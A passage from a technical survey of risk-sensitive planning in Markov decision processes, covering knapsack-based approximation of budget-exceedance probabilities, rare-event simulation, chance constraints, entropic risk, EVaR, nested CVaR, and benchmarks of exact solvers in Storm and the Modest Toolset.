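Gopalan, Klivans and Meka (2010), in *Polynomial-Time Approximation Schemes for Knapsack and Related Counting Problems using Branching Programs*, keep the running totals but merge those that give the remaining costs nearly the same probability of fitting. Their algorithm works backwards from the last number on the list. The probability falls as the running total rises, so neighbouring totals can form one group if their probabilities differ by less than a factor of 1 + η. Any nonzero probability is at least 1/2ⁿ, so about n/η groups are enough at each stage. Binary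 search finds the boundaries between groups without checking every total.

Gopalan and colleagues prove that this method also works for costs that are not independent. The probability of adding the next number may depend on a state that changes at random from stage to stage, and the running time grows with the square of the number of states. Their theorem assumes that each stage adds either a fixed number or nothing, but a step with several possible costs can be split into stages, one for each cost, so that a run adds exactly one of them. The method therefore covers every fixed policy whose Markov chain has a moderate number of states and whose runs all end within a moderate number of steps, which includes all chains of that size without cycles. The method doesn't cover chains in which a run may go round a cycle exponentially often before it uses up the budget.

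These algorithms estimate the probability of staying within a budget, but a planner who worries about rare failures needs the probability of exceeding it. For the list 3, 5, 6, 7, which totals 21, a selection exceeds 18 exactly when the numbers left out add up to less than 3. Similarly, for any chain with a fixed number of steps T and a largest step cost c, we can replace each cost x with c − x. The original total exceeds the budget B exactly when the new total is below cT − B, so the algorithms also give the failure probability with a small relative error.

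Merging also works when the policy has choices, at least in models without cycles. From any given state, the lowest achievable failure probability can only rise with the running total, so running totals for which this probability is similar can again be grouped. Averaging over outcomes and picking the best action do not increase the relative error, so each step back from the goal adds only the small error from merging. A planner can therefore find, in polynomial time, a policy whose failure probability is at most 1% above the lowest possible. This is compatible with the PSPACE-completeness of the exact question, because that proof uses models in which an exact answer depends on telling apart two probabilities whose relative difference is exponentially small.

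Both 2010 algorithms take time roughly proportional to n³/ε. *Faster Deterministic Approximation for Counting Knapsack* (Jin, Park and Saha, 2026) reduces this to about n^2.4/ε^1.4. Its algorithm sorts the numbers by size and assigns them alternately to two halves. Nearly all selections within the budget then split almost evenly between the halves, so the algorithm can ignore uneven pairs when it combines the results. Gopalan and colleagues' algorithm handles several budgets at once and takes polynomial time as long as the number of budgets is fixed.

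### Simulating a known model

Simulation also works when the model is known. A computer simulates independent runs under the policy and counts those that exceed the budget. This method needs no table, so large state spaces and long numbers hardly matter, and it works for any policy that can choose its actions quickly. About a million runs are enough to estimate any probability to within 0.001 with 95% confidence.

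The rarer the failure, the more simulated runs are needed to bound its probability. If the failure probability is p, all n runs stay within the budget with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which drops to 5% when p is about 3/n. So after n runs without a failure, one can say with 95% confidence that p is at most about 3/n. To certify at that confidence that p is at most one in a million, a planner needs about three million runs without a failure.

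A policy that only just meets the limit has a 5% chance of passing this test, because all three million runs must be free of failures. Even a policy ten times safer than required passes only about 74% of the time. If one run fails, the planner needs about 4.7 million runs in total for the same certificate. Estimating a probability of one in a million with a relative standard error of 10% takes about 100 million runs.

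The confidence level applies to a policy chosen before the simulation. A planner who simulates 1,000 policies and picks one with a clean record may have picked a lucky one. To be 95% confident about all 1,000 at once, the planner needs about 9.9 million clean runs for each.

### Sampling rare failures

Importance sampling changes the transition probabilities so that failures become common, then corrects for the change. Suppose a policy exceeds its budget only if six independent delays all occur, each with probability 0.1, so the failure probability is one in a million. If the simulation gives each delay a probability of 0.5, one run in 64 fails. Each failing run is weighted by (0.1/0.5)⁶ = 0.000064, the ratio of its true probability to its probability in the simulation. The average is 0.000064/64, again one in a million. A standard error of 10% now takes about 6,300 runs instead of 100 million.

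The ideal change to the transition probabilities would make every run fail and give every run the same weight. It multiplies each transition's probability by the failure probability after the transition and divides by the failure probability before it. But if these failure probabilities were known, there would be no need to simulate, so in practice the new transition probabilities come from a guess about how failures happen.

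If the guess overlooks a route to failure, the results can look precise and still be wrong. Suppose the policy also exceeds its budget when a certain part breaks, which happens with probability 5 in a million, and the simulation leaves this probability unchanged. The true failure probability is now about 6 in a million, but a batch of 6,300 runs has only about a 3% chance of including such a breakdown. Without one, the estimate is close to 1 in a million, with a reported standard error of about 10%. The standard error is calculated from the same runs, so it can't reflect an event that none of them contains. The method is still correct on average, because the rare batches that include a breakdown give estimates that are much too high, but a single batch will probably give an estimate that is six times too low.

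Splitting copies promising runs without changing the probabilities. The planner sets a series of levels for the running total and simulates until some runs reach the lowest level. It then starts many new runs from the states in which they reached it, and repeats this for each level up to the budget. The estimate is the product of the fractions of runs that get from one level to the next. With six levels and a chance of 0.1 at each, 5,400 runs per level give a standard error of about 10% of the estimate, provided the chance of reaching the next level doesn't depend much on the state.

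This method works well if the total cost climbs gradually. It copies only runs whose total is already high, so it can miss failures caused by a single huge cost late in a run whose total was low until then. The runs at the higher levels may also descend from just a few early ones, in which case they resemble each other and a formula that treats them as independent understates the error.

Rounding can keep a simulation from missing routes. Stefankovic and colleagues describe how Martin Dyer used this method for #Knapsack in 2003. His algorithm rounds the numbers down, counts the selections that fit after rounding and draws some of them at random. It then checks what fraction of the drawn selections also fit with the original numbers, and multiplies the count by this fraction. In the example with 21 stages, half of all selections fit after rounding, and about 66% of those also fit with the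 original numbers, which gives the correct 33%.

The fraction is large enough to measure. With a unit of B/n², rounding lowers a sum by less than B/n, so a selection that fits only because of rounding exceeds the budget by less than B/n. Its largest number must be above B/n, so removing that number gives a selection that truly fits. At most n selections can be reduced to the same one this way, so at least one in n + 1 of the selections that fit after rounding truly fits. Jin and colleagues report that a 2025 refinement of this approach by Feng and Jin takes only about n^1.5/ε² time, which for long lists is less than any known deterministic method needs.

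To estimate how often a policy with rare failures fails, one can round the costs up and sample from the runs that fail after rounding. These include every run that fails under the original costs. If almost none of the sampled runs fail under the original costs, the fraction that do is hard to measure, but the failure probability of the rounded model is still a guaranteed upper bound on the true one.

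### Chance constraints

Many planners want a high expected reward as well as a low risk. Under a chance constraint, the probability that the total cost exceeds the budget B must be at most δ (here δ is not the rounding unit). The planner looks for the policy with the highest expected reward among those that satisfy this constraint. Even finding any policy that satisfies the constraint is NP-hard, so a polynomial-time algorithm has to relax the constraint as well as the reward.

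The algorithm in McMahan's *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (2024) finds a deterministic policy that satisfies its constraint exactly and has an expected reward slightly below the best possible. It adds to each state the expected reward that the policy still has to earn, and rounds this number while leaving the costs exact. It can handle a limit on the expected cost or a budget that the total cost must never exceed, but not chance constraints, because of their NP-hardness.

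McMahan (2025), in *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, gives what it describes as the first polynomial-time algorithm with any guarantee for chance constraints. It finds a policy whose expected reward is at least that of the best policy under the original constraint. In return, it relaxes both numbers in the constraint, since the new policy is only sure to satisfy

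P(total cost > B + ε) ≤ δ + ε.

The algorithm rounds the running totals and adds a risk allowance to each state, which is the probability of exceeding the budget that the policy is still allowed. The allowance starts at δ, and at each step the policy divides it among the possible next states. With an allowance of 5% and two equally likely next states, it may give 5% to each, or 10% to one and nothing to the other. Choosing the best division is itself a knapsack problem, so the algorithm goes through the next states one at a time and rounds the allowance used so far. The rounding errors add up over states and steps, so the rounding unit has to be small enough to keep their sum below ε.

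The costs must not be too large, because ε is a fixed amount of money or time. If the costs are non-negative, a planner can avoid this condition by setting the allowed overrun as a percentage of the budget, such as 1%, because the number of rounded totals then doesn't depend on how large the costs are.

The running time is polynomial but very long. For one constraint, the theorem's bound grows with 1/ε³ and with the seventh power of the number of steps, which is 10¹⁴ for 100 steps. The error in δ is additive, so if δ is one in a million, ε has to be smaller than that to be useful, and 1/ε³ is then above 10¹⁸. The algorithm is therefore better suited to a 5% risk of delay than to rare disasters. McMahan also shows that if the number of constraints grows with the size of the model, even finding a policy that satisfies the relaxed constraints is NP-hard.

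A planner who can't accept any violation can run the algorithm with stricter limits, B − ε and δ − ε. The resulting policy satisfies the original constraint, but its reward is only guaranteed to match that of the best policy under the stricter limits, and there may be no policy that meets them.

Lu and Yi (2026), in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*, build this caution into the rounding. They study discounted costs, where late steps add almost nothing. With a discount factor of 0.95 and step costs of at most 1, all steps after the first 153 together add less than 0.01. Their method subtracts this remainder from the budget, rounds the budget down and rounds every cost up, so any policy that passes the rounded test is safe under the original constraint. But a safe policy can fail the test if its total cost often falls just below the budget, which is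 the clustering problem again.

Lu and Yi mainly study models with unknown transition probabilities. They show that a moderate number of observations is enough to learn a safe policy that is nearly as good as the best policy that has some margin of safety. They assume that some planner can solve the rounded problem but don't claim that this takes polynomial time.

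## Risk measures and inequalities that are cheaper to compute

Rounding coarsens the running total but still attaches one to every state. An exponential penalty makes the running total unnecessary.

Suppose the planner minimises the expected value of e^(γX), where X is the total cost and γ > 0 measures aversion to risk. With a running total of r and a cost of Y still to come, the penalty is e^(γ(r + Y)) = e^(γr)·e^(γY). The factor e^(γr) multiplies the value of every action, so it cannot change which action is best, and the planner may forget r. Write w(s) for the lowest expected value of e^(γY) from state s. Then

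w(s) = min over a of e^(γ·c(s, a)) · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · w(s′),

with w = 1 at the goal. The entropic risk of X is (1/γ)·ln E[e^(γX)], which converts the penalty back into units of cost. In these units, with v(s) = (1/γ)·ln w(s), the equation becomes

v(s) = min over a of [ c(s, a) + (1/γ)·ln Σ P(s′ | s, a) · e^(γ·v(s′)) ].

Ronald Howard and James Matheson published this modified Bellman equation in 1972. It differs from the ordinary one only in how it averages over the next states.

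For a fair coin flip between costs of 0 and 10, the entropic risk is 6.2 at γ = 0.1 and 9.3 at γ = 1. It approaches the mean as γ shrinks and the worst case as γ grows. For small γ, it is roughly the mean plus γ/2 times the variance. Unlike with a variance penalty, a planner can never lower the entropic risk by wasting money, because higher costs always increase it.

In the earlier fork with a budget of 10, the run arrives with a running total of 1 or 7. The exponential planner compares e^(5γ) for the safe action with 0.7·e^(2γ) + 0.3·e^(10γ) for the gamble. Whatever the running total, it chooses the gamble when γ is below about 0.083 and the safe action when γ is above it. The best policy for the budget takes the safe action after 1 and the gamble after 7, so no γ produces that policy.

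Su, Grand-Clément and Petrik (2024), in *Risk-averse Total-reward MDPs with ERM and EVaR*, prove that some memoryless policy minimises the entropic risk if every memoryless policy eventually reaches the goal and the optimal value is finite. The linear program for expected cost finds this policy if we multiply each transition probability by e^(γ·c(s, a)). Unlike the exact algorithms for thresholds and CVaR, this one allows both positive and negative step costs.

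Discounting by a factor β multiplies the costs from step t onwards by β^t, which reduces the planner's effective risk aversion to γβ^t. The best action then depends on the time, though still not on the running total. Kun-Jen Chung and Matthew Sobel showed in 1987 how to solve this case with a separate equation for each step. *Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria* (2023) describes a 1976 example by Stratton Jaquette in which the best plan follows a cautious rule for one step and a rule with a higher mean reward from then on.

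Under entropic risk, discounting is also no longer equivalent to random termination. For expected cost, a discount factor of 0.9 has the same effect as a 10% chance of ending the run after each step. Su and colleagues consider a process in which every step costs 0.2. The discounted total is exactly 2 in every run, so its entropic risk is 2 for every γ. With random termination, the total also has mean 2, but its entropic risk rises with γ and becomes infinite at about γ = 0.53.

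### Which objectives allow a simple recursion

In *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes*, Marthe, Garivier and Vernade (2023) asked which other objectives allow this kind of recursion when runs have a fixed number of steps and no discounting. The recursion works backwards and picks, in each state, the action whose remaining cost scores best. This choice ignores the running total and what happens in other states, so the recursion works only if the score has two properties.

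Adding the same constant to two random costs must not reverse their ranking. Threshold probabilities violate this condition, because the better action at the fork changes when the running total rises from 1 to 7.

Mixing two random costs with the same third one, in the same proportion, must not reverse their ranking either. CVaR can reverse it. Suppose a coin flip decides whether a run ends at once with a total cost of 0 or reaches a fork, where the safe action costs 4 and the gamble costs 0 or 6 with equal probability. At the fork, the safe action has a CVaR of 4 at the 50% level, and the gamble has a CVaR of 6. From the start, the safe policy still has a CVaR of 4, but the gamble has a CVaR of only 3, because only a quarter of all runs cost 6, and they make up half of the worst 50%.

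Suppose a continuous score ranks random costs, and the order of any two costs stays the same when each is mixed with a third cost in the same proportions. By a classical theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, the score then ranks costs by the expected value of some function of the cost. Marthe and colleagues prove that adding the same constant to every cost also preserves the ranking only if this function is linear or exponential. Expected cost and entropic risk are therefore the only continuous objectives, up to rescaling, that the recursion optimises exactly. The theorem does not cover quantiles, which are not continuous in the required sense, but mixing can change how they rank costs.

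The theorem concerns a method, not computational complexity. A planner can get around it by adding the running total to the state, as *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) does with a "stock" variable. The theorem also does not apply to checking a fixed policy, where a recursion may compute several quantities together, such as the mean and the variance.

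### Infinite and irrational values

In the task where each attempt costs 3 and succeeds with probability 1/4, the equation is w = e^(3γ)·(1/4 + (3/4)·w). It has a finite positive solution only if e^(3γ) is below 4/3, or γ below about 0.096. At γ = 0.05, the entropic risk is about 16.3, compared with a mean of 12. At 0.096 and above, it is infinite because each failed attempt multiplies the penalty by at least 4/3 and the probability by 3/4, so the terms in the expectation never shrink.

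With non-negative rewards this can't happen. *Entropic Risk for Turn-Based Stochastic Games* (Baier, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2023) studies a planner who wants a high total reward R and minimises the expected value of b^(−γR), where the base b is e or a rational number above 1. A step with reward r multiplies this value by b^(−γr), which is at most 1, so the factor can be read as the probability that the run survives the step. The planner then minimises the probability of surviving every step, and memoryless policies suffice for that.

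The entropic risk can be irrational even when all inputs are rational. If the total reward is 0 or 1 with equal probability, b is 2 and γ is 1, the entropic risk is 2 − log₂ 3. With γ = 1/2, even the expected penalty is irrational, at (1 + 1/√2)/2. Baier and colleagues show that deciding whether the best entropic risk reaches a given threshold is in PSPACE when all inputs are rational. They give no better general bound, even for a fixed policy. If the rewards, γ and the threshold are small numbers, the decision takes polynomial time, both for a fixed policy and for the best one.

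With base e, they could prove the problem decidable only by assuming Schanuel's conjecture, an unproved statement about exponentials. The difficulty is that two expressions in e might be equal, and no number of computed digits can confirm that. *On the Existential Theory of the Reals Enriched with Integer Powers* (Gallego-Hernández and Mansutti, 2025) removed the assumption by using known limits on how close a polynomial with integer coefficients can come to zero at e without being zero. With these limits, finitely many digits are enough to decide whether the expressions are equal. For rational inputs and a fixed algebraic γ (a root of a nonzero polynomial with integer coefficients, which includes every rational number), the problem is in EXPTIME.

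Approximation takes much less computation. Baier and colleagues compute the best entropic risk to within ε in time polynomial in the size of the model, the number of digits required, γ times the largest reward, and 1/γ divided by the smallest non-zero reward. In a model without cycles, the recursion only adds, multiplies and compares positive numbers, so relative rounding errors stay small and a modest number of digits is enough, however many digits the costs have.

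### Bounds on the probability of a high total

Entropic risk is seldom what a planner wants to know, but it limits what the planner does want to know. Whenever X is at least B, the number e^(γ(X − B)) is at least 1, and otherwise it is still positive. Therefore

P(X ≥ B) ≤ e^(−γB) · E[e^(γX)]

for every γ > 0. This is the Chernoff bound, and one picks the γ that makes it smallest.

In the chain that adds 3, 5, 6 and 7, each with probability 1/2, a stage with cost c contributes a factor of (1 + e^(γc))/2 to the expectation. The expectation can therefore be computed by multiplying four factors instead of listing sixteen selections. The best γ, about 0.33, gives an upper bound of 0.344 on the probability of reaching 18. The true probability is 2/16, or 0.125.

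Two older inequalities need even less, only the total's mean or its mean and variance. By Markov's inequality, a non-negative total reaches B with probability at most its mean divided by B. By Cantelli's inequality, a total with variance σ² exceeds its mean by a or more with probability at most σ²/(σ² + a²). The table compares all three inequalities on the same chain, on the task with repeated attempts, and on a 100-stage chain where each stage costs 1 with probability 1/2.

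| Event | True probability | Markov | Cantelli | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain 3, 5, 6, 7 reaches 18 | 0.125 | 0.583 | 0.346 | 0.344 |
| Repeated attempts reach 30 | 0.075 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.48 |
| Repeated attempts reach 90 | 0.00024 | 0.13 | 0.017 | 0.0048 |
| Hundred stages reach 80 | 5.6·10⁻¹⁰ | 0.63 | 0.027 | 4.3·10⁻⁹ |

The exponential bound is much tighter than the others when many independent costs add up and the budget is well above the mean. It can be looser than Cantelli's when the budget is close to the mean or the tail is heavy, as with the budget of 30 in the repeated-attempts example. All three bounds take little computation for a fixed policy, so it makes sense to compute them all and keep the lowest.

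An upper bound below the permitted failure probability proves that the policy is safe. If the hundred stages are allowed to reach 80 at most once in a million runs, the exponential bound proves safety without any simulation. A bound above the limit proves nothing. Suppose the first chain is allowed to reach 18 in at most 20% of runs. It does so in only 12.5%, but all three bounds exceed 20%. If the limit were 10%, the policy would violate it, but the bounds would not change, so they cannot distinguish the two cases. Proving a violation requires a lower bound, for instance a few failing runs whose probabilities already add up to more than the limit. These bounds can be easy to compute despite PP-hardness because they do not have to decide cases where the failure probability is close to the limit.

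Any γ gives a valid bound, so the calculation can avoid irrational numbers. A planner with integer costs can choose e^γ = 1.4, which makes every number in the calculation a fraction, and still get 0.344 for the first chain. If the fractions become too long, the planner can round them up and the bound remains valid.

The exponential (Chernoff) bound also helps with choosing a policy. For a fixed γ, the policy with the lowest entropic risk also has the lowest bound, so the planner can solve one modified Bellman equation for each of several values of γ and keep the policy with the lowest bound overall. Cantelli's bound can't be minimized this way because it depends on the mean and variance together. The exponential bound also allows negative costs, which occur when a battery recharges or a trader makes a profit.

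### Entropic value-at-risk

One can also fix the failure probability t and ask for the smallest budget that the exponential bound can certify. Setting the bound equal to t and solving for B gives the entropic value-at-risk (EVaR), which Amir Ahmadi-Javid introduced in 2012:

EVaR = min over γ > 0 of (1/γ) · [ ln E[e^(γX)] + ln(1/t) ].

(Strictly, this is an infimum, since the best value may only be approached as γ grows.) EVaR is never below CVaR, which is never below VaR. At the 25% level, the chain 3, 5, 6, 7 has a VaR of 14, a CVaR of 17.5 and an EVaR of about 18.9, and its highest possible total is 21.

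EVaR avoids two weaknesses of entropic risk. It takes a level such as 5%, which a planner can choose more easily than entropic risk's parameter γ. Converting hours to minutes also multiplies EVaR by 60, as it should, whereas entropic risk changes in a more complicated way unless the planner adjusts γ.

Su and colleagues find a policy with nearly the best EVaR by solving the entropic problem for each γ in a finite grid. The policy is memoryless, and one grid can serve several EVaR levels. They test the method on a gambler who wins each bet with probability 0.68 and must stop on going broke or reaching a capital of 7. At the 20% level, the best policy is to quit immediately. At 40%, the gambler bets one unit at a time but quits when only one is left, so every game ends with 1 or 7. At 70% and 90%, the simulated games end with the gambler either broke or holding 7.

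### Searching among exponential policies

Since EVaR only bounds the VaR and CVaR, the policy with the best EVaR need not be the best exponential policy for either. *Efficient Risk-sensitive Planning via Entropic Risk Measures* (Marthe, Bounan and colleagues, 2025) therefore computes the best policy for every γ in a range. For runs with a fixed number of steps, there are only finitely many such policies, because a small change in γ usually leaves the best policy unchanged. The algorithm uses the gap between the best and second-best actions to calculate how far γ can move without changing the best policy, then moves γ that far. Finally, it computes the threshold probability, VaR or CVaR of each policy and keeps the best one.

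They tested this on a shop that holds at most ten items and orders stock over ten periods. The range contained 20 different policies. The table shows how many runs in a million have a total profit at or below a given fraction of the best achievable mean.

| Policy | 25% of mean | 33% of mean | 50% of mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| True optimum, using the running total | 0.63 | 8.2 | 785 |
| Best of the 20 exponential policies | 12.6 | 84 | 3,260 |
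| Policy with the lowest exponential bound | 23.3 | 118 | 3,280 |
| Policy with the highest mean | 111 | 424 | 5,730 |

At the lowest threshold, the exponential policies reduce the ordinary policy's failures by a factor of nearly nine, but the true optimum reduces them by a further factor of twenty. Only a policy that reacts to the profit so far can close that gap. Marthe and colleagues report that the gap can be insignificant in models with very scarce rewards.

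For CVaR at the 5% level, where higher is better, the best of the 20 policies scores 32.5, the policy with the best EVaR scores 32.3 and the one with the highest mean scores 31.5, so the differences are small. Nobody can tell in advance how many policies the search will find in a range of γ. For each one, the algorithm stores the whole distribution of the total, which may be as large as the expanded state space. When the model's costs are long numbers, the algorithm has to approximate these distributions, and it then returns a good policy without an exact certificate.

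### Applying a risk measure at every step

Nested risk measures restore the Bellman equation in another way. Andrzej Ruszczyński developed them for MDPs in 2010. Instead of measuring the risk of the total once, the planner replaces the average over next states with a risk measure ρ at every step:

J(s) = min over a of [ c(s, a) + ρ(J(s′)) ].

In *Risk-Averse Stochastic Shortest Path Planning*, Ahmadi, Dixit and colleagues (2021) use CVaR and EVaR for ρ to plan a rover's route. The state alone determines the best action, so the planner doesn't need to track a running total.

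If ρ is the entropic risk, applying it at every step gives the entropic risk of the total. Su and colleagues point out that, among measures that depend only on the distribution of the outcome, only the entropic risk has this property. For CVaR, the nested value is a different quantity from the CVaR of the total.

In the coin-flip example, one outcome gives a total cost of 0 and the other leads to a choice between a sure cost of 4 and a gamble on 0 or 6. At the 50% level, the nested calculation gives the gamble a value of 6 at the point of choice. The worst half of the coin flip leads there, so the gamble's value at the start is also 6. The safe action has a value of 4, so the nested calculation selects it. But the CVaR of the total cost is 3 for the gamble and 4 for the safe action, so minimizing that CVaR selects the gamble.

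The argument for nesting is that a nested plan still looks best at every later step, a property called time consistency. Someone who minimises the CVaR of the total plans to gamble, but would prefer the safe action after reaching the fork and recalculating at the 50% level. This conflict arises only if the planner resets the level at the fork. A planner who carries forward the remaining allowance, as in the exact algorithm for CVaR, keeps to the original plan.

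Nesting also suits a planner who distrusts the model. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) explains that a large class of risk measures, including CVaR, amounts to taking the worst average over a set of alternative probabilities. For nested CVaR at the 50% level, an adversary may double the probability of any transition at each step. In the example, the adversary makes both coin flips certain to go badly, which gives the value of 6.

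Over many steps this becomes extreme. For the hundred stages that each cost 1 with probability 1/2, the CVaR of the total at the 50% level is about 54, while the nested value is 100, the total when every stage incurs its cost. The nested value also depends on when the planner learns the outcome. A cost of 6 with probability 1/4 has a nested value of 3 if one draw decides it and 6 if two coin tosses decide it, although the distribution of the total is the same. This makes a nested value hard to explain to someone approving a budget. In the shop experiment, the nested version of the threshold probability led to a policy whose profit was certain to be at most half of the best mean profit.

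Nested CVaR can also underestimate the CVaR of the total cost, so a nested value below a limit does not prove that the total meets it. Suppose a coin flip leads either to a sure cost of 1 or to a cost that is 10 with probability 0.04 and 0 otherwise. At the 50% level, these branches have CVaRs of 1 and 0.8, so the nested CVaR is 1. The worst half of all runs consists of the 2% that cost 10 and another 48% that cost 1, so the true CVaR is 1.36.

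The nested value can also be infinite when the CVaR of the total is finite. Ahmadi and colleagues claim that the nested value is finite whenever every policy has a positive probability of reaching the goal within some fixed number of steps. The task with repeated attempts is a counterexample. It meets this condition, but at any level up to 75%, the worst outcomes of each attempt are all failures, so the equation becomes J = 3 + J, which has no finite solution. The CVaR of the total in this task is only about 36, even at the much stricter level of 10%. Su and colleagues also warn that nested CVaR can be unbounded.

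## Running times of exact solvers

An exact method for a budget or for CVaR has to track the running total, but it doesn't have to hold the whole expanded state space in memory. Most published running times come from probabilistic model checkers, which are programs that compute probabilities and expected costs from a description of an MDP. PRISM, Storm and the Modest Toolset are widely used examples.

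### One cost level at a time

The value q(s, b) is the highest probability of finishing from state s with a remaining budget of b. An action with cost k reduces the budget to b − k. Since k is never negative, q(s, b) depends only on values with the same or a smaller remaining budget. A program can therefore solve all states for a budget of 0, then for a budget of 1, and so on. Each level is a copy of the original model, and the program can delete it once no later level depends on it.

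In the task where each attempt costs 3 and succeeds with probability 1/4, the probability of succeeding within budget b is q(b) = 1/4 + (3/4)·q(b − 3) for b ≥ 3, and 0 for smaller budgets. This gives 1/4 for budgets of 3 to 5, 7/16 for budgets of 6 to 8, and about 0.944 for a budget of 30. The program has to store only the last three values, even for a budget of a billion.

Zero-cost steps stay on the same level. If these steps form cycles, the values on that level depend on each other, and the tools usually compute them by running value iteration until they converge.

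The method saves memory but not time, because the program still has to work through B + 1 levels for a budget of B, so the running time remains pseudo-polynomial. The saving shrinks as step costs grow, since a program has to keep the last c levels if a step can cost c. When a single step can use up half the budget, as in some of the lists used in the hardness proofs, the method saves little memory. A planner who wants the policy as well as its probability of success also has to store or recompute an action for every state on every level.

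### Budgets in the Modest Toolset

*Efficient Algorithms for Time- and Cost-Bounded Probabilistic Model Checking* (Hahn and Hartmanns, 2016) compares this method with the ordinary expansion on four communication protocols and a randomised consensus protocol, in which several processes toss coins to reach agreement. The experiments ran on a desktop computer with 16 GB of memory, with a limit of 30 minutes per run. For most models, the budget is the value at which the probabilities had practically stopped changing. The table gives some of the results. K is a parameter of the consensus protocol, and the times for the level-by-level method exclude building the model.

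| Model | Budget | Original states | Expanded states | Time to build them | Level by level | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backoff, 7 hosts | 229 | 206,000 | 44.7 million | 273 s | 6 s | 127 MB |
| Retransmission, 64 frames | 630 | 0.4 million | 206.9 million | 826 s | 17 s | 137 MB |
| Consensus, 4 processes, K = 4 | 2,653 | 41,000 | 53.9 million | 365 s | 37 s | 62 MB |
| Consensus, 4 processes, K = 8 | 7,793 | 80,000 | not finished | over 30 min | 222 s | 85 MB |
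| Consensus, 6 processes, K = 2 | 2,175 | 1.2 million | not finished | over 30 min | 1,383 s | 679 MB |
| Backoff, 10 hosts | not reached | 22.2 million | not finished | over 30 min | over 30 min | not given |

The consensus rows let us separate the effects of model size and budget. Going from K = 4 to K = 8 with four processes doubles the number of states and nearly triples the budget. The time rises sixfold, close to the product of the two increases, but the memory rises by little more than a third. Going from four processes with K = 4 to six with K = 2 lowers the budget by about a fifth but multiplies the number of transitions by 44. The time rises by a factor of 37, again close to the product of the two changes.

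The backoff model with ten hosts was not solved because it had too many states, although its budget would probably have been small, at around a thousand. The running time rose from 49 seconds with eight hosts to 425 seconds with nine, and another increase by the same factor would bring it to about an hour.

The largest budget in these tests was only 8,219. On the consensus model with 80,000 states, the tool processed about 65 levels per second, so a budget of a billion would take about six months. Large step costs would become a problem sooner, because Hahn and Hartmanns replace a step that costs r with a chain of r steps that cost 1 each. A single step that costs a million therefore adds about a million states to the model.

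A second method removes intermediate states in advance until every remaining transition costs exactly 1, so that each level takes a single round of updates. On the largest version of a protocol for sharing a cable, with 2.7 million states and a budget of 8,219, this cut the time from 1,270 to 211 seconds but raised the memory from 606 MB to 3.8 GB. It was also the only one of the paper's methods to solve the consensus model with six processes and K = 4, which took about 19 minutes. It did badly on the retransmission protocol. In one version, it raised the number of possible outcomes over all transitions from half a million to 166 million and needed 13.9 GB. It ran out of memory on the next larger version, which the plain level-by-level method solved in 50 seconds with 318 MB. A third method, which lists the memoryless policies a planner could follow between one costly step and the next, often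 hit the time limit.

### Reading a whole distribution

Solving every level gives the threshold probability for every budget up to B without extra computation. For a fixed policy, these probabilities give the distribution of the total up to B, from which any quantile in that range can be read. The distribution and the mean together also give the CVaR, because subtracting the contribution of the better outcomes from the mean leaves the contribution of the worst fraction. The aim of distributional model checking is to compute such distributions, whereas older tools returned only an average or a single probability.

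For models in which the planner can choose a policy, Hahn and Hartmanns describe the curve of highest probabilities as the distribution of the total cost under one optimal policy. This is wrong in general, because different budgets may call for different policies. In the earlier model with a first cost of 1 or 3, followed by a safe cost of 3 or a gamble on 1 or 6, the highest probabilities of staying within 2, 4 and 6 are 1/4, 3/4 and 1. If these were the distribution of the total cost under one policy, its mean would be 4, but no policy in that model has a mean below 5.

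The curve is still correct for each budget taken separately, so it correctly shows which budget suffices with probability 99% under the best policy for that budget. It can't be used to find the lowest CVaR, because that requires a distribution that a single policy produces.

### Several budgets in Storm

*The Probabilistic Model Checker Storm* (2020) describes the same saving. Users can attach costs to the model without including the running total in its description, and Storm then answers a budget question through a series of computations on the small model.

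Storm also handles several budgets at once. For a Mars rover with 175 units of time and 100 units of energy, each combination of remaining time and remaining energy is a separate level, which makes 176·101 = 17,776 levels. A third budget of 100 would multiply this by 101. Storm deletes the results for a level as soon as it can, but with several budgets it may have to keep the results for several earlier levels, one for each way of using time and energy in the next step.

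The first tests of this method, in 2018, ran on a machine with 192 GB of memory and a two-hour time limit. Among the runs that finished, the expanded state space needed up to 36 GB and the level-by-level method up to 5 GB. The level-by-level method was faster on most models and scaled better with the budgets. With small budgets the expansion was sometimes faster, because it contains only the reachable combinations of state and running totals, whereas a level includes every state of the model.

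In *Multi-cost Bounded Tradeoff Analysis in MDP*, Hartmanns, Junges and colleagues (2020) turn the intermediate results into plots for decision makers. For the rover, a plot can show how the chance of success depends on the time and energy left, so a planner can see whether a policy would still do well if the battery held less than expected.

The expanded state space is still used when the planner cannot fully observe the current state. In *Multi-Cost-Bounded Reachability Analysis of POMDPs*, Bork, Katoen and colleagues reduce budget questions for such models to ordinary questions about reaching a target in an expanded model. For fully observable models too large for Storm's multi-objective analysis, the simulator in the Modest Toolset samples policies and simulates them. This gives only a lower bound, with a stated confidence, on what the best policies can achieve.

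### CVaR with and without linear programming

Meggendorfer tested both of his CVaR algorithms, one that solves a linear program for each candidate VaR and one that stores a polygon of trade-offs for each state. He ran them on an ordinary desktop computer, with 10 GB of memory for the Java program. In the grid models, a robot has to reach its charging station by crossing an area where a janitor wanders, and it must stand still whenever the janitor is close. The other two models describe the FireWire and wireless LAN protocols. Each step counts as 1, so the CVaR is the expected number of steps in the worst 10% of runs.

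| Model | States | Mean | VaR | CVaR | Time for the mean | Linear programs | Value iteration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, width 4 | 1,270 | 6.7 | 8 | 11.0 | 0 s | 2 s | 0 s |
| Grid, width 8 | 3,196 | 13.1 | 16 | 17.6 | 1 s | 199 s | 2 s |
| Grid, width 16 | 6,396 | 19.3 | 22 | 23.6 | 2 s | 2,373 s | 11 s |
| Grid, width 32 | 12,796 | 35.9 | 39 | 40.8 | 15 s | over 1 h | 221 s |
| FireWire | 138,130 | 166.2 | 167 | 167.0 | 3 s | out of memory | 3 s |
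| Wireless LAN | 87,345 | 48.0 | 61 | 62.3 | 1 s | out of memory | 1 s |

Value iteration builds the polygons for one level from those of earlier levels, so it can delete levels it no longer needs. When every step costs 1, it needs only the previous level. The linear programs can't save memory this way, because each one describes all levels up to the candidate VaR at once. FireWire has about 300,000 state-action pairs, so a candidate of 167 needs some 50 million flow variables. It took both the number of states and the size of the costs to fill the memory.

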